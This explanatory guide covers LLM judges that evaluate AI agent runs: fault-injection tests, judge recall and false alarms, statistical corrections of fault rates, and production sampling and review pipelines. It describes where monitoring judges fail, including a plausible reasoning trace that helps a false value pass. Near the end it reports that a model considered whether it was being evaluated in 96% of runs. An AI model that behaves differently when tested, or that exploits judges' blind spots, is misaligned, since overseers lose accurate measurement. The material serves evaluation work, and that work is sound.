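The model had to see the trajectory to detect faults that left the reply unchanged. When it saw the whole trajectory but was told to judge the reply, it caught every refund that skipped the check or paid the wrong amount, but only 32 of 50 requests for an invented product's policy and 6 of 50 repeated order lookups. It seems to have noticed mistakes involving money without being told to look for them, but often overlooked smaller ones. Changing the instruction raised paired discrimination from 0.69 to 1.00.

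### When a judge's recall shifts

These four tests ran on a newer version of Ollama, the program that serves the model. The model's weights and the reply judge's prompt had not changed, but the judge's recall on the four faults it couldn't see fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. Its false alarms on the original 100 sound runs also fell, from 33 to 23. An operator who tracked only recall would have concluded that the judge had become worse at finding these faults, when it had never been able to find them. The 14B step judge was much more stable, changing only 8 of its 400 verdicts.

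Examples in a judge's prompt can shift its verdicts too. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" examples shown to a judge of question answering. With mostly "yes" examples, the measured accuracy of the same answers rose by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. Using mostly "no" examples had no comparable effect. Teams should repeat their tests whenever they change the prompt, the examples, the model or the software that runs it.

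### Whether the results hold elsewhere

Scripted runs at a support desk are a narrow test. Mohammadi also let the 14B model handle 60 cases as the agent. The rules found faults in 13, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge caught only 6 of these, but it had caught 44 of 50 injected early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that read like a resolution, which is harder to spot than the injected holding message. The reply-only judge caught 11 of the 13 but also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the rules had passed. Thirteen faulty runs are too few to rank the judges, but they show that recall can be much higher on injected faults than on faults the agent makes itself.

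Some injected faults contained an extra clue. In 75 runs, the agent refunded the full price but its reply stated the lower, authorised amount. When the model handled refunds itself, it always stated the amount it had actually refunded. The contradiction may have helped judges that saw the whole trajectory, though in the tests of view and instruction they also caught all 25 skipped eligibility checks that had no such contradiction.

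*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) repeated the method on simulated health records. The study injected 416 faults into 193 sound runs, such as ordering a drug for the wrong patient, multiplying a dose by ten or skipping a laboratory check. Six open-weight models judged the runs with different amounts of evidence. The table shows the models' average results when they were told to examine each step.

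| What the judge sees | Paired discrimination, answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, answer changed | Sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the records returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The results followed the same pattern as those from the support desk. Most of the reduction in false alarms came from giving the judge the records returned by the tools, which it needs to tell whether a reported value is right. Adding the agent's own reasoning didn't help, and it lowered paired discrimination on misreported clinical values by 0.18, perhaps because a plausible explanation in the trace made a false number easier to accept.

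A judge could also score well on such tests by flagging any run that looked edited. Ghafouri checked for this with 60 harmless edits, such as reordering the fields of a request, and found they made little difference.

Different evaluators missed different faults. The benchmark's own grader passed all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check. A rule-based checker caught all 38 but missed every wrong clinical code, while most of the judges caught nearly all of both kinds of fault. The checker combined with a majority vote of the judges caught 97% of the faults. This test is a poor guide to how many false alarms the combination would raise on new runs, because the sound runs were chosen partly for passing the checker.

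### BabelJudge and the preference for length

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) uses injected flaws to test judges for biases. It damages a copy of a good answer and asks the judge which version is better, once in each order. To test for length bias, it adds repeated sentences, making the copy longer and worse.

As a judge, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters preferred the padded answer in 7.5% of comparisons in English, 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. Each figure comes from 40 comparisons based on ten answers, so the model chose wrongly 3 times in English and 10 times in Hindi. The order of the answers was a bigger problem. Across all types of damage, the model gave the same verdict in both orders for 63% of the English pairs and 48% of the Swahili pairs.

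BabelJudge also defines nine ways to damage an agent's trajectory. One changes the value of a tool argument and another inserts a call to a tool that doesn't exist, to test whether a judge notices these errors. A third pads the trajectory with redundant steps to test whether a judge prefers longer runs. KC reports no results for these tests, so BabelJudge provides no evidence yet on how often judges fail them.

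Other studies provide some evidence on how well judges detect wrong arguments in tool calls. The 14B step judge on the support desk caught every invented product number, and Ghafouri's judges had a paired discrimination of 0.83 to 0.93 on wrong patients, doses, units and codes. Detecting calls to undefined tools doesn't require a judge, because a script can compare each call with the list of available tools.

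### Rare faults and false alarms

The 14B step judge raised no false alarms in 100 sound runs, but this doesn't show that its true false-alarm rate is zero. If the true rate is F, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 100 runs is (1 − F)^100. That chance falls to 2.5% when F is 3.62%, the upper end of the usual 95% interval.

Such a rate would matter a great deal if faults were rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 refund runs are faulty. With its overall recall of 85.7%, the judge would flag about 428 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 3.62%, it would also flag about 344 of the 9,500 sound runs. Its precision would be

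428 / (428 + 344) ≈ 0.55

so nearly half of its flags would be wrong. If the false-alarm rate really were zero, its precision would be 1. A test on 100 sound runs can't distinguish these two cases. To bring the upper limit down to 0.5%, the tester would need about 736 sound runs without a single false alarm, and the judge's precision would then be at least 90% at the same recall and fault rate.

For the strongest judge in Ghafouri's study, 63% of flags would be correct if 5% of runs were faulty, but only 25% would be correct if 1% were faulty. An operator can still use such a judge to choose runs for human review, but blocking every run it flags would be much harder to justify.

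### Correcting the measured fault rate

An operator may want to know how many runs are faulty rather than which ones. The share that the judge flags is the wrong figure for this, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed faults. If the true fault rate is π, the judge's recall is R and its false-alarm rate is F, the flagged share p is

p = πR + (1 − π)F = F + π(R − F)

Solving for π gives

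true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

If a judge with a recall of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 flags 9% of runs, the true fault rate is (0.09 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.05, or 5%. In 1,000 runs, the judge would flag on average 42.5 of the 50 faulty runs and 47.5 of the 950 sound ones, or 90 in total.

Medical statisticians have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in R and F. When most runs are sound, the false-alarm rate contributes most of that uncertainty, so it helps to have people label more sound runs than faulty ones. If the judge's true false-alarm rate were 7% instead of 5%, the corrected fault rate in the example would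 fall from 5% to 2.6%.

The formula becomes unstable when recall (R) is close to the false-alarm rate (F), because it then divides by a number near zero. It also gives wrong estimates if R and F were measured on runs that don't represent the real ones. If the tester measured a recall of 88% on injected early stops but the judge caught only 46% of the real ones, the estimate would be about half the true rate, even with no false alarms.

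Comparing two agents is riskier still, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. Suppose two refund agents both have a true fault rate of 5%, but the judge falsely flags 5% of the first agent's sound runs and 8% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes longer replies. If the shop uses the 5% false-flag rate for both, the second agent's fault rate will appear to be 8.6%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a comparison on exam questions in which using one model's error rates for both models gave a confident but wrong result about which was better. A shop should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each agent.

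### Combining human and judge labels

Prediction-powered inference estimates the fault rate without calculating recall or the false-alarm rate. People label a small random sample, and the judge labels both that sample and a much larger set of runs. With "faulty" as 1 and "sound" as 0,

true rate ≈ judge's average on the large set − average of (judge − human) on the sample

Suppose the judge flags 9% of 10,000 refund runs as faulty. In a separate random sample of 400 runs, people find 20 faulty runs and the judge flags 36. The judge therefore overcounts by 16 runs in 400, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the fault rate is 9% − 4% = 5%.

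The sample alone also gives 5%, so the judge is worth using only if it makes the estimate more precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the methods, including a version called PPI++:

true rate ≈ h + λ(J − j)

Here h is the share of the sample that people labelled faulty, j is the share of the sample that the judge flagged, and J is the share of the large set that it flagged. If j is higher than J, the sample probably contains, by chance, a larger share of faulty runs than the large set, so the formula lowers the estimate. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human labels. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and when λ is 1, the formula is the same as the original method.

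Applying the published variance formulas to the refund example, with the judge's recall at 0.85 and its false-alarm rate at 0.05, gives these approximate 95% margins:

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5% ± 2.1 points |
| Correction using recall and false-alarm rate | 5% ± 2.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5% ± 2.3 points |
| PPI++, with λ = 0.45 | 5% ± 1.7 points |

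Only PPI++ improves on the human labels alone here. Its estimate is as precise as one from about 620 human labels, so the judge saves the shop from labelling another 220 runs. Lee and colleagues found similar limits with real judges. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbot replies, none of seven judges was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

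However, prediction-powered inference needs a sample with the same fault rate as the large set. Suppose the shop had added extra faulty runs, so that 20% of the sample was faulty. The judge's false alarms and misses would nearly cancel out, shrinking its average error to 1 point, and the estimate would be 8% instead of 5%. The formula based on recall and false-alarm rate would still give 5%, provided those two rates hadn't changed. PPI++ is therefore the better choice with a fresh random sample, but the older formula is safer when someone has deliberately added faulty runs.

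### Why studies of judges disagree

The best judge in Advani's tests on customer-service runs had an AUROC of 0.64, while recent models exceed 0.9 on AgentRewardBench. Both results can be right because the tests differ in several ways.

Even within one study, how well a judge detects faults depends heavily on the type of fault. The same 14B judge caught every skipped eligibility check but only 18% of invented promises. Ghafouri's judges were worst at misreported clinical values, with a paired discrimination of 0.45. Of 40 reviewed runs that judges had wrongly passed, nine had explanations that noted the contradiction between the reported value and the record. Those judges had detected the error but still passed the run. Advani's false successes resemble the invented promises more than the skipped checks.

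An accurate judge can also fail when one piece of evidence is hidden. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether four judges could tell correct tool arguments from wrong ones. The correct value appeared in an earlier tool result, but the judges saw only the first 1,000 characters of that result. When those characters included the value, AUROC was between 0.92 and nearly 1. When they didn't, AUROC fell below chance, to between 0.40 and 0.49, because a wrong value was still visible and the judges preferred it. With the full history, AUROC returned to at least 0.98 for the three judges that could read it. In the refund example, a log that cut off the policy before the fee clause could lead a judge to reject the correct $102 and accept $120.

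A reference answer can help in such cases. Ma and colleagues had a separate model read the full history and write down the expected value without seeing the agent's proposal. With this reference, all four judges reached at least 0.98 even when the original source was hidden. But when the researchers added misleading excerpts from the history, which happened to contain the agent's wrong value, all four judges gave that value higher scores.

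A correct reference doesn't help every judge. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges' scores for planned tool calls with a program's scores. Seeing the correct calls raised some judges' agreement with the program but lowered GPT-5.4's by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9 points. On medium and hard requests, Gemini agreed with the program as well with a reference from an unrelated task as with the correct one. Verma and colleagues conclude that Gemini relied too heavily on the reference. If it had, though, the unrelated reference should have lowered its agreement much more than the correct one did. Having any reference may instead have changed how strictly it scored.

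Some low results are partly due to the scoring rule. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), judges separately scored original and damaged runs by research agents. A judge succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score, so ties counted as failures. The best results were below 55%. A judge that gave every run 4 out of 5 would score 0%, so a result near 50% doesn't mean that a judge was close to guessing. A judge that gives tied scores is useless for choosing between similar runs, but the test can't show whether it missed the damage or detected it but rated it too minor to change the score.

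Stronger models usually judge better. In Ghafouri's study, paired discrimination was 0.67 for the 8B version of Qwen3 and 0.81 for the 32B version. Specialised training was a less reliable way to improve judging. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, scored 0.73, while the general model of the same size scored 0.81. MedGemma also passed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, and no other judge passed any. The judges in both this study and *trajectory-judge* were open-weight models well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so they probably make more errors than current leading models.

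## Running semantic evaluation on live agents

Unlike benchmark tasks, live requests don't come with a recorded correct result. When a customer writes to the refund agent, an evaluator has to work out the right result from the order, the policy and the request. Code can do this for a restocking fee, but not for a customer who wants advice on whether to repair or replace a product. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in use or in pilots, and 15 had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs. Coding teams could at least compile the code and run its tests, but most of the others had no fast, automatic way to check results.

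An evaluation can also come too late to prevent harm. One team's agent prepared insurance approval requests, and the team learned of the agent's mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients. Reviewing finished runs therefore can't replace checks before a payment.

Customers, tools and models also change after launch. In Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), a vendor survey, 70% of regulated enterprises and 41% of unregulated ones updated their agent software at least every three months. An evaluator that worked well on one version of an agent may therefore be judging a different version a few months later.

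Live traces also contain private data. Pan and colleagues found that 69% of the deployed agents they surveyed retrieved confidential data. The shop can remove names and card numbers before a judge reads a run, but careless removal destroys evidence. If a script replaces every card number with "card", the judge can't see that the refund went to a stranger. Replacing the numbers with "card A" and "card B" keeps the difference visible. The shop could also run the judge on its own machines. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* that small self-hosted models were fast and cheap enough to judge an agent that investigates faults in a cloud platform, though they checked those verdicts only informally.

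### The order of checks

A practical order starts with the cheapest check and ends with the most expensive:

1. **Coded checks and loop detectors run on every run.** They cost almost nothing, and they should run as soon as the agent finishes, because a payment record may have changed by evening.
2. **A cheap classifier ranks the runs.** It doesn't decide which runs are faulty, only which ones deserve attention first.
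3. **A judge reads the risky runs and a sample of the others.** The risky runs include those that a coded check flagged, those near the top of the ranking, and those with an action that would be costly if wrong, such as a refund to a new card.
4. **People review disagreements.** If the judge passes a run that a coded check failed, the judge may be wrong, the check may be wrong, or the policy may be unclear. The shop needs to know which.

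Coded checks can miss many failures. Phan and colleagues' rules, which searched tool outputs for signs of trouble, caught 57% of the failed runs in one collection and 31% in another. With one call to a GPT-5 mini judge, the figures rose to 98% and 90%. But all the runs in both collections had failed, so the study doesn't show how many sound runs the judge would flag. Rules written for a particular policy, such as "no refund before an eligibility check", would probably catch more than a search for error messages.

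A classifier that recognises false successes from word counts, like Advani's, needs labelled examples, which a new agent doesn't have. In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) rank runs without training or model calls. Their script looks for signs such as a customer rephrasing a request or asking for a human, a failed tool call, or a loop. It also looks for thanks, because developers can learn from successes. Three reviewers, who didn't know how each run had been chosen, read 300 τ-bench runs and marked those that suggested a way to improve the agent. They marked 82% of the runs the script chose, 74% of those chosen for having at least ten user messages, and 54% of those chosen at random.

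The script's lead over the simple length rule could be due to chance, since each method supplied only 100 runs. The reviewers agreed only moderately with each other, and the customers were simulated. But both methods clearly beat random selection at finding runs worth reading.

Some runs should still go to the judge at random, whatever their rank. hamel.dev's *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* points out that a classifier favours the problems it can already detect, and that user complaints miss whatever users don't report. The customer who was refunded $18 too much, for example, is unlikely to complain.

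People also need to review a random sample, because a coded check and a judge can both miss the same fault. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, every team that used judges also used human review. The judge gave a confidence rating for each answer, and experts reviewed the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest.

### One day of 10,000 runs

Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 runs in a day. The coded checks flag 60, another 440 include a risky action, and the shop adds the 500 others that the classifier ranks highest. The judge reads all 1,000, plus one in ten of the remaining 9,000.

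According to Phan and colleagues' figures, judging 73 runs with one call each cost between $0.11 and $1.33 in total, depending on the model, at June 2026 prices. A method that makes several calls per run cost $2.46. The example assumes that human review takes ten minutes per run, the middle of the range in *Beyond Final Answers*.

| Stage | Runs | Cost or time |
|---|---|---|
| Coded checks and loop detector | 10,000 | Almost nothing |
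| Classifier, at a millisecond per run | 9,500 | About 10 seconds |
| Judge, flagged, risky and top-ranked runs | 1,000 | $1.50 to $18 |
| Judge, one in ten of the rest | 900 | $1.30 to $16 |
| People, disagreements | 160 | 27 hours |
| People, random runs on which judge and checks agree | 20 | 3 hours |

The judge costs at most $35, and the reviewers need 30 hours, which is about one working day for four people. Reviewing all 10,000 runs by hand would take more than 1,600 hours.

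At these prices the shop could afford to have the judge read every run, for $15 to $183 a day. Phan and colleagues' company can do this for its own agent, which completes hundreds of runs a day. But the shop may not have enough staff time to check the false alarms. If 1% of the 8,100 unread runs were faulty, a judge with a recall of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would find about 69 more faulty runs and flag about 400 sound ones. People would need another 78 hours to review them. If the shop mainly wanted to estimate the fault rate, it would still make sense to judge every run and have people read only some of the flagged ones.

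Other agents cost far more to judge. Sol cost 82 cents per task on OSWorld-Pro, where the judge reads a screenshot for every step. At that rate, 10,000 runs would cost $8,200.

Phan and colleagues keep the price low partly by shortening the runs. Their script limits the text of each run to 50,000 characters and trims steps that look normal before those that look like errors. In a long refund run, the policy would count as a normal step, so the shop should exempt the policy text from trimming to ensure the judge receives the fee clause.

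### How many runs it takes to see a rare fault

If a fault occurs in a share f of runs, the chance of including at least one case in a random sample of n runs is

1 − (1 − f)^n

For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs, the chance of sampling at least one case reaches 95% at n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 3,000 runs. With 900 random runs a day, the shop would have a 59% chance of sampling such a fault by the end of the first day and more than 95% by the end of the fourth. The agent would make the mistake about 40 times over those four days.

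A faulty run can be sampled without anyone noticing the fault. If the judge detects only half of such faults, the shop needs about 6,000 runs for the same 95% chance. A coded check for the fault would find every case on the first day, but someone has to know about the fault before writing the check. Random sampling is most useful for faults nobody has thought of yet.

### Reweighting a sample chosen by risk

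Suppose, for simplicity, that the shop finds every faulty run among the 1,900 that the judge read. There are 100 among the 1,000 high-risk runs and 9 among the 900 random ones, for a total of 109, or 5.7%. This is not the agent's fault rate, because the sample has a much larger share of high-risk runs than the agent's overall traffic.

To correct for this, the shop counts each faulty run as 1/p runs, where p is the chance that the judge would read it:

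estimated faulty runs = 100 × 1/1 + 9 × 1/0.1 = 190

The fault rate is therefore about 1.9%, a third of the unweighted figure. It is also less certain than you might expect from a sample of 1,900, because 90 of the 190 faulty runs are inferred from only nine. Allowing for chance in those nine, the true rate could be roughly 1.4% to 2.7%.

Without reweighting, a change in sampling can look like a change in the agent. If the shop read two in ten low-risk runs instead of one in ten, it would expect to find 118 faulty runs among 2,800. The unweighted rate would fall from 5.7% to 4.2% although the agent had not changed, while the reweighted rate would stay at 1.9%.

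The shop has to store p with each run when it draws the sample, since it may not be able to reconstruct the ranking later. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which samples three imperfect runs for every one with full credit, keeps this probability in each run's record. Weighting cannot correct for runs whose p is zero, so if the judge read only high-risk runs, the shop would know nothing about the other 9,000.

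A real judge also makes mistakes, so its results need the corrections for recall and false alarms. The shop should measure both rates separately for high-risk and low-risk runs before combining the groups, because faults in the high-risk runs may be easier to recognise.

### Turning confirmed failures into regression tests

A regression test checks that a fault someone has repaired doesn't return. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed started with a small set of questions and approved answers, then added real interactions that experts had reviewed. For the refund agent, the shop could build a test from a confirmed failure in four steps:

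1. **Recreate the situation.** The tester copies the order, the messages and that day's policy into a test database, with an invented customer in place of the real one.
2. **Write down the correct result.** This includes the final state and any rule the agent broke.
3. **Test the check.** It should fail the original run and pass a corrected one.
4. **Run the repaired agent several times.** The shop repeats this whenever it changes the model, the instructions or a tool.

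A copy of the original case is sometimes too easy a test. For the run in which the agent skipped the eligibility check but still paid the right amount, the tester should add a version with an ineligible order, where skipping the check leads to a payment the shop doesn't owe.

One clean run proves little if the fault was intermittent. An agent that makes a mistake in 10% of attempts will still get through ten attempts without it about 35% of the time, so ten clean runs are weak evidence of a repair. If the fault were still as common as before, the chance of 29 clean runs in a row would be below 5%.

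Running every test repeatedly gets expensive as the test set grows. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) addresses this for coding agents by comparing their recorded trajectories and choosing a smaller set of tasks that represents the range of behavior. A team using this method should probably keep its tests for serious faults even if they aren't selected, since those faults may be too rare to look representative.

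The shop can't estimate the fault rate of live runs from its test results, because the test set consists of situations that went wrong before. The results may also fail to carry over to live runs because an agent can suspect it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

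### Keeping the judge fixed

If the share of runs that the judge flags rises from 9% to 12%, the agent may have become worse, customers may be asking for harder things, or the judge may have changed. To rule out a change in the judge, the shop has to keep the judge's model, prompt and serving software unchanged, and store all three versions with each verdict. In *trajectory-judge*, updating only the serving software changed how many runs a judge flagged.

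The shop also needs to have the judge reassess a set of labelled runs, both sound and faulty, at regular intervals and before any change, and to compare the verdicts run by run. A rise from 5 to 8 false alarms in 100 sound runs could be chance if the judge's answers vary, but a new judge that flags every run with a split payment has a specific problem that someone can fix.

Stable results on old runs don't guarantee good results on new ones. If the shop starts selling subscriptions, a labelled set with no subscription runs can't show how the judge handles them. The daily human reviews supply new labels. The randomly selected runs in those reviews matter most, because a set built only from disagreements would make the judge look worse than it is.

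Providers eventually withdraw models, so the shop can't keep the same judge forever. Pan and colleagues found that agents' prompts and evaluations become tied to a particular model's behavior, and that some teams keep an old model running beside its replacement because an upgrade can break their workflow. When the shop replaces its judge, it could have the old and new ones assess the same runs for a week to see how much of any change in the flagged share came from the new judge.

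### How common the practice is

Many more teams record what their agents do than evaluate it. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports a survey with 1,340 responses from November and December 2025. About 89% of respondents had some form of observability for their agents, but only 52% ran evaluations on test sets and 37% evaluated live runs. Among those with agents in production, 94% had observability, 45% evaluated live runs, and 23% did no evaluation.

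LangChain sells observability and evaluation software, and its respondents probably include many of its users. Nearly two-thirds of respondents worked in technology, and about half were at companies with fewer than 100 people. The true shares across all companies with agents could well be lower.

Pan and colleagues, most of them at universities, provide more independent figures. Of 31 practitioners with deployed agents who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check outputs, 52% used model judges and 42% used rules. The figure for judges is close to LangChain's 53%, which covers only organisations that run evaluations. But the 74% includes cases where an expert approves each action, which a team can do without measuring how often its agent is wrong.

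*AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, 19 relied on developers to do the testing as a side task, and 17 had low confidence that updating the model improved their product.
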